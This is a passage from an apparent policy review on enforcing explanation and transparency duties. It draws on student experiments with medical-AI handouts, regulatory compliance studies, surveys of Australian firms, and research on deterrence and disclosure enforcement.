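Even when their work was graded, only 20% of students reported the personal data used in a decision, and 47.1% gave a way to report misuse or harm. Nahar and colleagues suggest that students did not understand these requirements or could not meet them. Difficulty is an unlikely explanation for the first figure, since one line listing a photograph, an age and a gender would have been enough. The students more likely relied on their software tools, which do not produce that line. Some students encouraged users to report problems but gave no contact point. The device was fictional, so they had no real address to give, but they could have invented one.

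The researchers also assessed quality separately from compliance, by judging whether a nurse or patient could use each explanation. They included only the handbooks written for nurses and the handouts written for patients, because students in the first experiment had chosen their own audience. The most common fault was requiring expertise in machine learning, which affected 87.7% of the handouts in the first experiment and 85.7% in the second. Because the samples were small (57 and 70 handouts, inferred from the percentages), the researchers could have missed a true improvement of up to about 14 percentage points. Even that improvement would have left almost three quarters of the handouts too technical for the average patient.

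A typical handout in either experiment showed the photograph of the eye with some areas highlighted. Almost half did not explain what the highlighted areas meant. Many used standard machine-learning terms that most patients would not understand, such as "kappa" and "confusion matrix". A few contained explanations that even an expert could not have understood. One student printed a row of numbers showing how much each pixel along the top edge of the photograph had influenced the result. Another attributed a diagnosis to "image_embedding_973", a variable inside the model with no obvious medical meaning. Faults this serious affected 12.0% of the handouts in the first experiment and 12.9% in the second.

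Grading did significantly improve one aspect of quality, how far explanations took account of the way people would use the device. A handbook failed if, for example, it reported different accuracy for different age groups but did not tell nurses which patients to treat with extra care. A handout failed if it gave a result without telling the patient what to do next. Across both experiments, 66% of the work had this fault. Under grading, 24.3% of the handbooks and 78.6% of the handouts still had it, so nurses benefited much more than patients.

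Nahar and colleagues think the handbooks improved because students could not write even a perfunctory section on harms, safeguards and reporting without thinking about how people would use the device. If so, legislators could make enforcement more useful by choosing requirements that are difficult to meet without considering the reader. A rule requiring every credit refusal to state what the applicant could change might work. However, students in the second experiment were also told who their readers were, which may explain part of the improvement.

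### A reading test that a good explanation can fail

The policy's requirement of an eighth-grade reading level seems easy for an enforcer to check. The researchers measured reading level with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses average sentence length and syllables per word. Only four of the handouts passed, and no student passed on both the handbook and the handout.

One of the handouts the researchers praised told the patient, in three sentences, that the scan showed proliferative diabetic retinopathy, that abnormal blood vessels were growing in the retina and could cause blindness, and that the patient should urgently see an eye specialist. Those sentences score at about grade 11 on the formula, largely because "proliferative", "diabetic" and "retinopathy" have 14 syllables in total. A patient needs the name of the disease to look it up or tell a doctor. Strict enforcement of the formula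 would push developers to remove the name, while a handout full of short, empty sentences would pass.

The researchers' own judgements were better suited to the purpose but took more work. The researchers had interviewed regulators, medical professionals and patients, and attended diabetes conferences over two years. Two raters who separately assessed 40 explanations agreed almost perfectly. However, no nurses or patients tested the students' explanations, and the researchers acknowledge that their own backgrounds may have made them harsher than ordinary users. Few authorities could prepare this thoroughly for every type of AI system they oversee.

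### A grade is not a fine

The experiments compared enforcement with no enforcement, and did not test escalation. The students knew in advance that compliance would count towards their mark, and they handed in their work only once. Nobody sent them a warning, returned a poor handout for revision or threatened a harsher penalty if the second attempt was no better. An experiment closer to the enforcement pyramid would have included these steps, and might have had better results, because a student who learns why a handout failed can improve it. Losing part of a course mark is also a small penalty compared with a fine based on a company's turnover.

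The researchers also did not randomly assign students to the graded and ungraded groups, which came from different semesters. The two classes had similar backgrounds, but the task had changed along with the enforcement. Students in the second experiment knew who their readers were, and their policy stated a purpose for each kind of reader. These changes should have made useful explanations easier to write, so they can't explain why most of the handouts remained unsuitable for patients. But they make it harder to tell how much of the rise in compliance came from grading.

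The experiments differ from real enforcement mainly in that each student works alone. A company under pressure can hire a designer or a medical writer and test a handout on patients before releasing it. Nahar and colleagues point out that regulation in medicine and aviation typically relies on specialists, consultants and several layers of internal control. Their experiments cannot show whether a large enough fine would lead an AI developer to pay for similar support.

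### Unable or unwilling

The results still bear on whether firms are able to comply, because the students were marked on plain language and still failed to write it. Almost every student in the first experiment reported finding it hard to write clearly, and one thought that plain language might conflict with the complexity of machine learning. The students were fairly experienced and had recently studied the subject, so a small company that gives the job to whichever engineer is free is unlikely to do better.

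Some students saw the task as somebody else's job. "Engineers should be spending more time working on actual systems than writing up documentation," one wrote. Stronger penalties might change that student's priorities, but would do less for a student who had tried and failed. The experiments can't show how many students were in each position. An experimenter could find out by training some groups and raising the stakes for others.

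The barrier also exists outside the classroom. Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice*, a survey of people who build AI systems, found that they also struggle to provide suitable explanations for different audiences. At least some developers seem willing to provide explanations. Smith and Jain (2027), in *When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason*, surveyed 323 Android developers about requiring apps to show a reason when they ask for a user's location. Most supported the requirement, although they could do so in a survey without having to comply with it.

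Teaching may have influenced the students more than the policy did. Almost all (98% in the first experiment) included a highlighted image in their explanations of individual results, and most made it with tools from their course. This suggests they would have written better handouts if the course had covered writing for patients, but Nahar and colleagues did not test this. They recommend developers practise on real or simulated users, as medical students do with actors who play patients.

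They also suggest that language models could criticise drafts. A model could remove much of the jargon in these handouts, and a developer who uses one probably needs less skill to write a clear explanation. But fluent prose would not correct an explanation based on a misused software tool, and a model cannot supply a complaints address that the company has never set up.

In an earlier project, described in *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues (2024) had student researchers design explainability policies. They argued that people with little experience could write meaningful policies in a moderate amount of time, but the later experiments suggest that writing the policy is the easier part.

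### How sharply people respond to penalties

Cason and Gangadharan's *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (2006) tested Harrington's model, in which an agency rarely inspects trusted firms but closely watches those it has caught cheating. Participants only chose whether to comply or violate, so skill played no part.

The participants were 114 undergraduates at Purdue University, who each made 61 choices and earned between $6.75 and $15.25. Participants in the trusted group had a 20% chance of inspection and faced a fine of 50 experimental dollars, while those in the watched group had a 50% chance and faced a fine of 300. Watched participants who passed an inspection had either a 10% or a 90% chance of returning to the trusted group, depending on the round. After each choice, the game had a 90% chance of continuing, so participants had reason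 to consider later choices but couldn't be sure they would get to make them.

In the most informative case, complying costs 200, while a watched participant who violates faces an expected fine of only 150, so violating is cheaper in any single round. But if passing an inspection brings a 90% chance of release, each round of compliance gives the participant a 45% chance of moving to the trusted group, where the expected fine is just 10. The model predicts that everyone under watch will comply at that chance of release, and that nobody will if it is 10%.

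The participants responded in the right direction, but much less sharply:

| Cost of complying | Chance of release after passing an inspection | Predicted violations under watch | Observed violations under watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 200 | 90% | 0% | 37% |
| 200 | 10% | 100% | 49% |
| 375 | 90% | 100% | 64% |
| 375 | 10% | 100% | 81% |

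When compliance cost 200, a better chance of release cut violations from 49% to 37%, but the model predicted a fall from 100% to zero. The model was more accurate in the trusted group, where participants violated 73% to 93% of the time whenever it predicted that they always would. Cason and Gangadharan compare their results with a similar experiment by Clark, Friesen and Muller, which used neutral labels instead of "comply" and "violate". Compliance in that experiment was 12% in the trusted group and 75% in the watched group, compared with 11% and 63% in the closest version of Cason and Gangadharan's game.

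A few stubbornly honest or dishonest people could have produced these averages, but Cason and Gangadharan found no such participants. Everyone violated at least a third of the time and complied at least 15% of the time. Nor did caution about risk explain the pattern. A model in which people make mistakes, but make fewer of them when mistakes are expensive, fitted well. If strategy *i* has an expected payoff of *U*ᵢ, a participant chooses it with probability

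exp(*U*ᵢ/μ) / Σⱼ exp(*U*ⱼ/μ),

where μ measures how error-prone people are. As μ approaches zero, they always pick the best strategy, and when it is very large they choose almost at random.

Suppose compliance costs 100 and the chance of release is 10%. Always complying is worth 3,000, complying only under watch about 3,125, and never complying 2,500. With the estimated μ of 976, the formula gives a 22% chance that a participant never complies, which matches the observed 22% violation rate under watch. Participants improved with practice, and μ fell from 1,144 in the first four sequences of play to 747 in the last three. A firm with a compliance department may calculate better than these undergraduates, although Cason and Gangadharan leave open whether groups make fewer errors than individuals.

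A penalty just large enough to make compliance worthwhile will therefore be too small in practice. Harrington's cheapest scheme leaves watched firms only slightly better off complying, and under the error model they would then comply about half the time. By the same logic, a penalty weaker than theory requires can still have some effect. If AI developers behave similarly, raising fines for empty explanations would gradually increase the number of real ones, with no threshold at which most firms switch.

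In the experiment, inspections always correctly showed whether a firm had complied. A related scheme by Greenberg adds a third group, for habitual offenders, that no firm can leave. Cason and Gangadharan note that this group can greatly reduce violations, but that if inspectors occasionally mistake a compliant firm for a violator, every firm eventually ends up in it and the agency has to inspect them all in every period. Such mistakes are likely when inspectors judge whether an explanation is useful, so an authority that monitors firms more closely for poor explanations would need to let them return to normal monitoring after a record of compliance.

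An authority may also get more from an inspection by checking past conduct. Cason and Gangadharan describe a tax experiment by Alm, Cronshaw and McKee (1993), in which taxpayers caught cheating were certain to be audited for either earlier or later years. Audits of later years produced less compliance, because people could cheat until they were caught and then report honestly until the extra audits ended. They could not change returns they had already filed. Past pollution often cannot be measured afterwards, but a bank can keep its refusal letters and the version of the scoring model behind each one. If the law required this, an authority that found a single false explanation could check several years of letters.

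## Surveys and interviews: how firms respond to enforcement

The laboratory experiments left out firms' lawyers, budgets and managers' opinions about the law. Parker and Nielsen (2006), in *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?*, asked 999 large Australian businesses what systems they had for complying with competition and consumer law, and compared firms that the regulator had investigated with firms that it had not. The survey was not about AI, but the regulator faced a problem similar to that of an authority that wants honest explanations. It could easily check whether a firm had a compliance programme, but not whether the programme worked.

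### Complaints desks and written policies

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) polices price-fixing and misleading advertising, among other things. At the time of the survey it had to take firms to court to have them fined. In the financial year 2003–2004 it received 48,724 complaints and inquiries, investigated 634 and took 20 to court. Since it could pursue so few cases, it pressed firms to police themselves. It almost always made a compliance programme a condition of settling a case, and it persuaded courts to penalise firms more heavily if they had no working programme.

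Parker and Nielsen posted their questionnaire to 2,321 of the country's largest businesses and made an average of 29 phone calls for each completed copy. About 43% replied. The questionnaire contained 21 yes-or-no questions about specific parts of a compliance system, because it is harder for a firm to exaggerate whether it has a hotline than how seriously it takes the law.

| Part of the system | Average share in place | Examples |
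|---|---|---|
| Handling complaints | 57% | 91% had a clear system for customer complaints |
| Communication and training | 31% | 45% had a written policy, but only 21% had sent at least half their staff to a seminar in five years |
| Managers' accountability and whistleblowing | 30% | 17% had outside professionals audit them for breaches |
| Measuring performance and discipline | 13% | 12% had disciplined an employee for a breach in five years |

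Almost three quarters of the firms had half or fewer of the elements. Parker and Nielsen called the results "partial, symbolic and half-hearted". Firms have commercial reasons to handle complaints whether or not a regulator is watching. Apart from complaints handling, the most common element was a written policy, which is also the easiest to produce. Lawyers interviewed for the project similarly said their clients would pay for a talk but not for an audit that might find problems.

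### After an investigation

Firms that the ACCC had investigated for a possible breach in the previous six years had significantly more of the elements in every group except complaints handling. For training and managers' accountability, the investigation made the difference, whether or not the firm then had to introduce or improve a compliance programme. Firms that had to do so showed a further improvement only in measurement and discipline, the most neglected group. Parker and Nielsen suggest that this may instead be because a firm caught breaking the law is more likely to have had somebody to discipline.

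They describe the investigated firms as having "many more" elements in place. *The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen, 2011), a later analysis of the same survey, gives a better idea of scale. It covers how managers handled compliance from day to day, for example whether they investigated the causes of failures. Past contact with the regulator (over mergers as well as breaches) was associated with better management, scoring 0.14 on a standardised scale where zero means no association. The association with the firm's resources, such as money and staff, was considerably stronger, at 0.37.

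The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't prove that investigations caused the improvements. Firms with poor systems were probably more likely to be investigated, in which case the comparison understates the effect. But uneven response rates may have made the effect look larger than it was. Only 20.2% of the firms that the ACCC's annual reports listed as targets of enforcement returned the questionnaire, less than half the overall rate. Firms that had reacted badly to enforcement may have been the least willing to answer questions about it.

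Parker and Nielsen saw some value in the formal elements. Firms with more of them also reported better everyday management, which was associated with better compliance. They concluded that counting elements is a reasonable way to judge firms in general, but can't replace a careful look at an individual firm. This reasoning applies only partly to explanations, because an empty explanation letter helps nobody, while an audit or a hotline helps a firm find its own mistakes. A closer equivalent to an audit or a hotline would be a bank's procedure for testing its letters against the scoring model. An authority could ask to see that procedure.

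### Threat and fairness

Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, examined the enforcement pyramid more directly. They measured how firms perceived the regulator's reactions and counter-reactions during an investigation. They looked for tit-for-tat and for *restorative justice*, in which the regulator and the firm discuss the harm and how to repair it.

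They found little evidence that tit-for-tat enforcement was happening. Where it did happen, a small amount of evidence suggested that it changed firms' behaviour but not their attitudes. Restorative treatment had a clearer effect on attitudes but none on behaviour.

The regulator may rarely have matched its response to a firm's conduct, or it may have done so without the firms noticing. Either would be a problem for the theory, because a firm that sees no link between its conduct and the regulator's next move has no reason to change its behavior. The study also found that firms that thought more highly of the law did not measurably act on that view. This weakens the hope that a credit manager who comes to believe in giving honest reasons will rewrite the bank's letters.

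The study of the "Fels effect" suggests that threat and fairness work best together. Allan Fels chaired the ACCC from 1995 to 2003 and aggressively publicised its cases in the media. He argued that publicity frightened firms into complying and protected the regulator from private lobbying. Business critics called it trial by media and warned that it would destroy goodwill. The survey went out shortly after Fels left, and Parker and Nielsen sorted 898 of the firms into three groups by their opinion of the regulator. The last two columns of the table compare each group with the first, after allowing for differences in size, resources, planning and past contact.

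| How firms saw the ACCC | Share of firms | Perceived threat (1 to 5) | Perceived fairness (1 to 5) | Everyday compliance management | Inclination to resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening | 46% | 3.49 | 2.80 | Baseline | Baseline |
| Unthreatening | 35% | 2.57 | 3.28 | Lower | About the same |
| Professional | 19% | 3.52 | 3.88 | About the same | Lower |

The "professional" group found the ACCC just as threatening as the first group did, but much fairer. They managed compliance just as actively, felt more obliged to obey the law and were less inclined to fight the regulator. Firms that thought the ACCC fairly just but unlikely to act did the least to comply, and their attitudes were no better than those of the frightened firms. This supports Ayres and Braithwaite's view that persuasion needs a credible threat behind it, but fewer than one firm in five saw the regulator the way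 their theory recommends. The causation could also run the other way, since a manager who already respects the law may view the regulator more favourably.

Firms that had dealt with the ACCC also scored higher on resistance (0.19) and on what Parker and Nielsen call game-playing (0.18), which means looking for loopholes and for ways to get what the firm wants without directly breaking the law. A bank with this attitude might respond to a warning about its letters by hiring a law firm to draft ten pages that are hard to challenge legally but explain nothing. The evidence on game-playing is weak, however, because the score combines only two questions, and its reported reliability implies that the answers barely correlated (about 0.16).

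### One manager's answers

All these results come from a form that one person at each firm filled in. That person was usually senior, and 42% were chief executives, company secretaries or chief financial officers. Their answers are good evidence of what managers think of a regulator, because only managers can report that. Their unflattering answers are also fairly convincing. Managers who audited for breaches had little reason to hide it, so the majority who reported no such audits were probably telling the truth. The students who explained the eye test were likewise more reliable when they admitted failure than when they claimed success.

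Favourable answers deserve more suspicion, because a manager who reports a clear system for complaints may be describing an inbox that nobody reads. Parker and Nielsen promised anonymity and asked specific questions, but they acknowledge that respondents may still have given the answers they thought they should. The same person also rated the regulator, the firm's attitudes and the firm's conduct, so respondents who rated everything generously could create a correlation between them.

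Managers may also not know whether their firm's explanations are true. A survey could establish whether a bank employs someone to compare its stated reasons with its scoring model, but not whether those reasons are true, because a manager who relies on a vendor's summary would sincerely report that they are.

### How structures come to count as compliance

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how a firm can believe it is complying while little changes. She studied how employers responded to anti-discrimination laws that left it unclear what they had to do to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers responded by creating anti-discrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures. These structures showed that the employer took the law seriously, whether or not they affected who got hired or promoted. In a passage that Parker and Nielsen quote, Edelman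 and colleagues wrote that such structures "do not guarantee substantive change".

In the next stage of Edelman's account, the structures become so common that judges come to expect them of a responsible employer. Courts then accept them as evidence of due diligence even where the underlying practices have not changed, so the regulated firms have in effect helped write the standard they are judged by.

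The legal scholar Ari Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy law, where companies can point to privacy officers, impact assessments and training while their products keep collecting data much as before. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) suggest in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* that the same may already be happening with AI. The GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" is loose enough to allow it. If most banks settled on a two-page notice about their "advanced statistical methods", an authority or a court might eventually accept that notice as the normal meaning of the phrase.

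Formal compliance would disable the enforcement pyramid more thoroughly than ordinary cheating does. If a firm hides a breach, the enforcer may still discover it and escalate. But if the enforcer accepts a formal structure as compliance, it will treat the firm as cooperative and return to milder measures.

Court cases sometimes show that a firm's compliance programme is weaker than it appears. In 2002 the ACCC took Wizard, an Australian mortgage lender, to court over an advertisement. The judge wrote that Wizard's letters and written evidence had given the impression of a formal compliance programme with a full-time officer in charge. Cross-examination revealed that compliance was only part of one manager's job, and Wizard never produced the document that supposedly set out the programme. In another case, the ACCC showed that a company in a cartel of fire-sprinkler firms had held compliance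 training for its Brisbane managers in 1995. One of the managers involved in the cartel didn't attend, and kept going to the cartel's meetings until May 1997.

Parker and Nielsen conclude that regulators and courts can recognise an empty compliance programme once it has failed, but are much easier to fool when they have to judge one in advance. A false explanation is rarely noticed. A cartel leaves overcharged customers who may complain, but an applicant who receives a plausible but untrue reason for a refusal will usually believe it. An authority that reviews explanations therefore usually has no known breach to work back from. To make up for this, it would have to test the explanations, for instance by changing the factor cited as the reason in the applicant's data and checking whether the model's decision changes.

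### Inside companies that build AI

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, in which researchers questioned or observed people who build AI systems in industry. In the older studies, individual employees usually improvised ways to explain models, without guidance or support. Studies since 2023 more often describe formal goals and requirements. German practitioners, for example, traced theirs to regulation, client demands, corporate risk management and internal ethics policies. Some companies now assess staff partly on how well they keep documentation.

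The threat of enforcement helps to explain this shift. Practitioners told researchers that they cited legal risk to get money and staff from their superiors, and that even laws not yet in force could help. Privacy came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns, which Deng and colleagues link to the strong influence of existing privacy laws. Work on explanations also gained support inside companies once customers visibly asked for it. The practitioners' accounts of legal risk fit the idea that a credible sanction can work without being used, at least for securing budgets.

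The effect on quality is much less clear. Practitioners in several studies feared that they were starting to write documentation only for compliance and test explanations mainly for show. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention a lack of organisational support, and a similar number report that even people assigned to this work lacked the necessary expertise. In one of them, Kaur and colleagues watched data scientists use tools designed to make models interpretable. The data scientists trusted charts they didn't fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour by the model, which in a firm would lead employees to document false explanations that they believed.

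Companies that build on another developer's model have an additional problem, because they often know little about how that developer designed it. Start-ups also find it harder than large companies to set aside time for this work.

Formality alone does not make the new roles and procedures symbolic. A company with nobody responsible for explanations is unlikely to produce good ones, and an employee with that job at least has a reason to learn how to do it. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators check whether employees in these roles have any influence over decisions. A firm could show, for instance, that it delayed a product because the product's explanations had failed a test.

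Most of this evidence comes from interviews, which 106 of the studies used, with an average of 27 participants. Only two used controlled experiments. Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning rather than generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The AI Office supervises these companies, among others, so there is very little independent evidence about how their staff respond to the rules on general-purpose models.

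### Fourteen duties at a start-up

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a workshop at a small AI company and the eight weeks that followed. In November 2025, eight employees spent 90 minutes discussing what the EU's AI Act would require of them. The company makes software that supports training and work in industry. Its products were not high-risk under the Act, so most of the duties did not apply to it, but its managers wanted to prepare.

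The group consisted of three AI engineers, four other software developers and a product owner. They worked through 14 requirements drawn from the Act, proposed a way to meet each one, and agreed where to place it on a chart of impact against effort. They placed most duties towards users, such as telling them they were dealing with AI and giving them proper instructions, in or near the high-impact, low-effort corner. They judged that automatic logging of the system's activity would take more work, but also rated its impact highly. They rated technical documentation, formal risk management and data governance as low impact and high effort, which put them in a corner of the chart labelled "Money Pit".

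The developers' reasons were practical. Customers' error reports were often incomplete, so the team already wanted a record of each step the system had taken. It installed one tool that met both this need and the logging requirement. A check found that the company's AI notices already met the Act's requirements. But the developers considered the benefits of technical documentation beyond compliance "negligible" and worried about keeping it up to date. The EU had not published the simplified template it had promised small firms, so the team was unsure whether to start writing or wait.

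Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers engage seriously with a duty when they can see that it helps users or improves the product, and treat duties that seem to serve only auditors as paperwork. But an enforcer depends on that paperwork to check everything else. If developers see no other use for a technical file, they are likely to write whatever will satisfy the inspector, and an inspector who has only the file can't easily tell that it is wrong. Pressure could still get more of these files written. When the Australian regulator forced firms to act, the elements that increased were the ones firms had been least willing to adopt on their own.

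People affected by a decision may fare no better than auditors. The start-up's developers cared about users, but the user of a loan-scoring system is the bank, not the person who is refused a loan. A vendor that wants satisfied customers has good reason to give loan officers a clear display, and much less reason to help them write a refusal letter that the applicant can dispute.

The workshop also changed how some participants talked about regulation. One saw governance less as "a necessary evil", and another was surprised by how much the law had in common with the company's own interests. Braithwaite hopes for roughly this effect from dialogue, although here a colleague led the conversation and participants faced no penalty. Participants may have been polite because Jarvers was both the researcher and the company's AI governance officer, even though an outside researcher helped run the session.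 Seven of the eight still agreed afterwards that governance competed with product quality for time and resources. Eight weeks is also too short to tell whether the enthusiasm would last through a busy product launch.

Logs like those from the logging tool could let enforcers rely less on goodwill. Developers who use logs to find faults have their own reasons to keep them accurate, which they don't have for a file written only for inspectors. An authority that doubted the reasons in a bank's letters could ask for the logs the vendor's engineers use for debugging and check them against what the system did.

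## Studies of sanctions in other industries

The Australian managers described enforcement from memory, but other researchers have compared how firms behaved under different styles of regulation. Jeroen van der Heijden, who studies regulation, has collected their results. He started with more than 1,000 journal articles that cite Ayres and Braithwaite's book and found 30 that directly measured how well responsive regulation performed. The Regulatory Frontlines blog post *Responsive regulation (4)*, from June 2020, summarises these 30 articles.

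Some of the articles discuss the same example, so they cover only 24 separate cases. Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives (strict state rules or leaving things to the market) in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten it made no difference, or the result depended heavily on how officials applied it, how firms experienced it and which other reforms were under way.

The eight-to-six split is nearly even. If the 14 clear results were coin tosses, at least eight would favour responsive regulation about 40% of the time. The count is also crude because it treats large and small gains alike, and four of the eight successes were reported without figures. Researchers often studied the effects within five years of the regulator's change of approach, which may have been too soon.

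The successes include higher sales tax revenue in Florida, energy savings by Chinese firms and modestly better compliance with human rights standards among clothing manufacturers. The last two support the enforcement pyramid less than they seem to. In the Chinese case, local regulators in Jiangsu province enforced new energy rules strictly at first and became more flexible once they knew which firms were willing to comply. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* calls this an "inversed" pyramid, because the approach was responsive but didn't start with persuasion. Islam and McPhail's article on clothing manufacturers is about the emergence of company reports on labour standards, and companies can publish more of these without changing anything in their factories.

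### When escalation works

The 30 articles focus more on how to escalate than on whether to. Officials need training or written guidance, because the pyramid gives them a lot of discretion and they may otherwise treat similar firms differently. Firms need to know in advance that the regulator will escalate, and they respond better if they expect to deal with the regulator repeatedly. An early fine can help by showing that the regulator is serious. Where the rule of law is weak, firms may take a friendly opening as a sign that they can manipulate the regulator.

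Van der Heijden also warns that regulators may choose easy cases over hard ones because they take less work and carry less risk of an embarrassing mistake. Under a transparency mandate, that would mean pursuing missing notices rather than false explanations. Outside groups also notice minor but visible breaches more readily than serious hidden ones, so a regulator that relies on their complaints could spend most of its time on missing labels.

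Bridget Hutter's study of railway safety points to another problem. Firms can have all the systems and procedures that the law requires but not use them, or employ staff who don't understand them. Van der Heijden concludes that monitoring, rather than the threat of the most severe sanction, keeps such firms alert.

Mascini and van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, examined whether inspectors can apply the theory of responsive regulation in practice. The theory assumes that each case has a correct enforcement style, that inspectors are able to use it, and that they can control its unwanted side effects. The study found problems with all three assumptions. Inspectors used different styles in comparable cases, could not always use the style that best suited the case, and came across to firms as more coercive than they intended.

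A restaurant owner who hears an inspector's friendly advice as a threat never experiences the persuasion at the base of the pyramid. Exaggerated fear may improve deterrence, as it did for the British water inspectors who relied on bluff, but it works against the trust that Braithwaite hopes to build through dialogue. Mascini and Van Wijk warn of a "vicious circle of antagonism" in which harsh treatment makes sceptical firms more sceptical.

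Food inspectors can point to physical evidence, such as a dirty kitchen. Officials have more room to disagree about whether a bank's refusal letter explains enough, so a privacy authority would probably find it harder to treat similar banks alike.

### Single penalties and combinations

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) is a *meta-analysis* of attempts to deter corporate crime. It converts the results of 58 studies into 80 "effect sizes" on a common scale and averages them.

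| Measure | Average effect on offending by companies |
|---|---|
| New or changed laws alone | Not significant |
| Punishment alone | Not significant |
| Regulatory policy alone, such as inspections | Significant deterrence, but not in every type of study |
| Several measures together | Significant and consistent deterrence |

Combined measures also deterred individuals. Schell-Busey and colleagues concluded that a mixture of interventions will probably work best, and compared such a mixture to responsive regulation. Braithwaite lists their review on his website as evidence that responsive regulation is effective.

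That goes somewhat further than the finding. An agency that inspects, trains and fines firms at the same time is using several measures without escalating, and its next step may not depend on how a firm behaved after the last one. The review therefore supports giving a regulator a range of tools, but it doesn't show that the regulator should use them in the pyramid's order. Braithwaite (2016) accepts in his reply to the review, *In Search of Donald Campbell*, that how to combine punishment and persuasion is still a question for research. He also stresses the review's finding on inspections, which he thinks deter firms by making detection more likely.

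Two years earlier, much the same team had reached a less encouraging result in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014). They divided the evidence into 40 categories and could calculate an average effect for 19 of them. Most of the averages pointed towards deterrence but were not statistically significant, and in some categories the intervention seemed to make offending worse. Regulatory policy worked consistently only on individuals, whereas the later review found a significant effect on companies. A 2021 handbook chapter, also called *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, draws heavily on the meta-analysis and describes the effects of regulatory sanctions on corporations as "wildly inconsistent". It finds that fines seem to work only in the short term, and only when very high.

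The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which grades such reviews, has low confidence in the more encouraging review, by Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016), and high confidence in the one by Simpson and colleagues (2014). Simpson and colleagues also found that studies with weaker designs, such as those without statistical controls, were more likely to show an effect.

Both reviews cover a very broad field. "Corporate crime" in the 2014 review ranges from price-fixing to failing to send a regulator a report, so a cartel and a missing AI training summary could both count as offences. Some of the studies measured only what people said they would do. In *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (2018), Rorie, Alper and colleagues, four members of the team, used their own data to argue that meta-analysis is problematic for such a loosely defined subject.

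Braithwaite replies that policymakers care about safety law because they want fewer deaths and injuries, so a study that links inspections to fewer accidents is useful even if it never measures crime. By the same reasoning, a study of explanation duties should measure whether applicants can correct mistakes or improve their chances, rather than how many letters comply. Safety researchers can use accident records, but there is no obvious equivalent for applicants who received a false reason and believed it.

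In *Restorative justice and responsive regulation* (2016), Braithwaite calls the evidence encouraging but says success depends mainly on how effective the chosen interventions are. Escalation only determines which intervention comes next. If a bank uses a scoring model that its vendor keeps secret, the effective intervention may be to pursue the vendor.

### A disclosure duty with a stopwatch

Company law resembles explanation duties more closely than pollution or price-fixing law does. Under Australia's *continuous disclosure* rules, a company listed on the stock exchange must, with some exceptions, immediately announce any information that a reasonable person would expect to materially affect its share price. Like the sender of a refusal letter, the company knows more than the reader and may prefer to say little.

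Desai and Ramsay, in *The Use of Infringement Notices by ASIC for Alleged Continuous Disclosure Contraventions*, describe how enforcement of Australia's continuous disclosure duty developed. At first, the stock exchange enforced the duty alone, through its listing rules. A 1994 law gave the duty statutory force, and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) gradually took over the leading role. But court cases were slow and expensive, and criminal prosecution was too extreme for most breaches. In 2004, Parliament therefore let ASIC issue infringement notices, with fixed penalties, for less serious cases.

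| Company's market value | Usual penalty | Penalty after a conviction, civil penalty or broken undertaking | Notices paid, 2004 to June 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over A$1 billion | A$100,000 | Probably court action instead | 3 |
| Over A$100 million, up to A$1 billion | A$66,000 | A$100,000 | 2 |
| A$100 million or less | A$33,000 | A$66,000 | 9 |

A company can refuse to pay, and ASIC has no power to enforce the notice. ASIC can instead ask a court for a civil penalty of up to A$1 million or, in the worst cases, seek criminal sanctions. A company that pays avoids this and admits nothing. The notices thus added a layer to the pyramid between informal pressure and litigation, although having paid an earlier notice is not a ground for a higher penalty next time.

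ASIC's notices were supposed to be quick, but they took an average of 248 days from the alleged breach. ASIC's target was about 90 days from finding the breach. Desai and Ramsay could not tell how much of the 248 days ASIC took to notice each breach and how much it spent on the procedure, which included a private hearing before an official who had not worked on the investigation.

It was often fairly easy to work out what had gone wrong. Solbec, a drug developer, should have told the exchange at 10.19am on 23 November 2004 about the limited results of an animal study of its cancer drug, but did not do so until 2.06pm three days later. Avantogen took about 55 days to reveal that trials of its cancer vaccine had failed. Nobody could time a bank's failure to explain a credit score this way, because the bank may never give the correct explanation.

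The rules have since become more lenient. ASIC's *Continuous disclosure* (2023) attributes the 2021 amendments to a parliamentary inquiry into class actions. Bell Gully's *Continuous disclosure*, a law firm's note, explains that under the proposal a company would commit a civil breach only if it knew the information was price-sensitive, or was reckless or negligent about whether it was. ASIC could still issue infringement notices without proving knowledge, recklessness or negligence. The studies below cover the earlier, stricter rules.

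### Forecasts and trading costs

Choi's *The role of enforcement strategy in disclosure regulations* (2015), a doctoral thesis, examined what happened as ASIC adopted responsive enforcement of this duty. Choi inferred compliance from how well financial analysts predicted company earnings and how easily investors could trade, rather than grading the announcements.

After ASIC had fully adopted the strategy, analysts' forecasts were closer to the earnings that companies later reported. The forecasts also differed less from one another, and analysts relied more on public information. These measures distinguish formal from substantive compliance fairly well, because forecasts should stay far apart when announcements contain no useful information and should be wrong when announcements are false.

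To study trading, Choi used the *bid-ask spread*, the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell a share. A dealer will lose money by buying shares from someone who has heard about a failed drug trial before the news is public. Dealers widen the spread to protect themselves from such losses, and can narrow it when they trust companies to announce bad news promptly. Spreads narrowed and trading increased as ASIC introduced the strategy.

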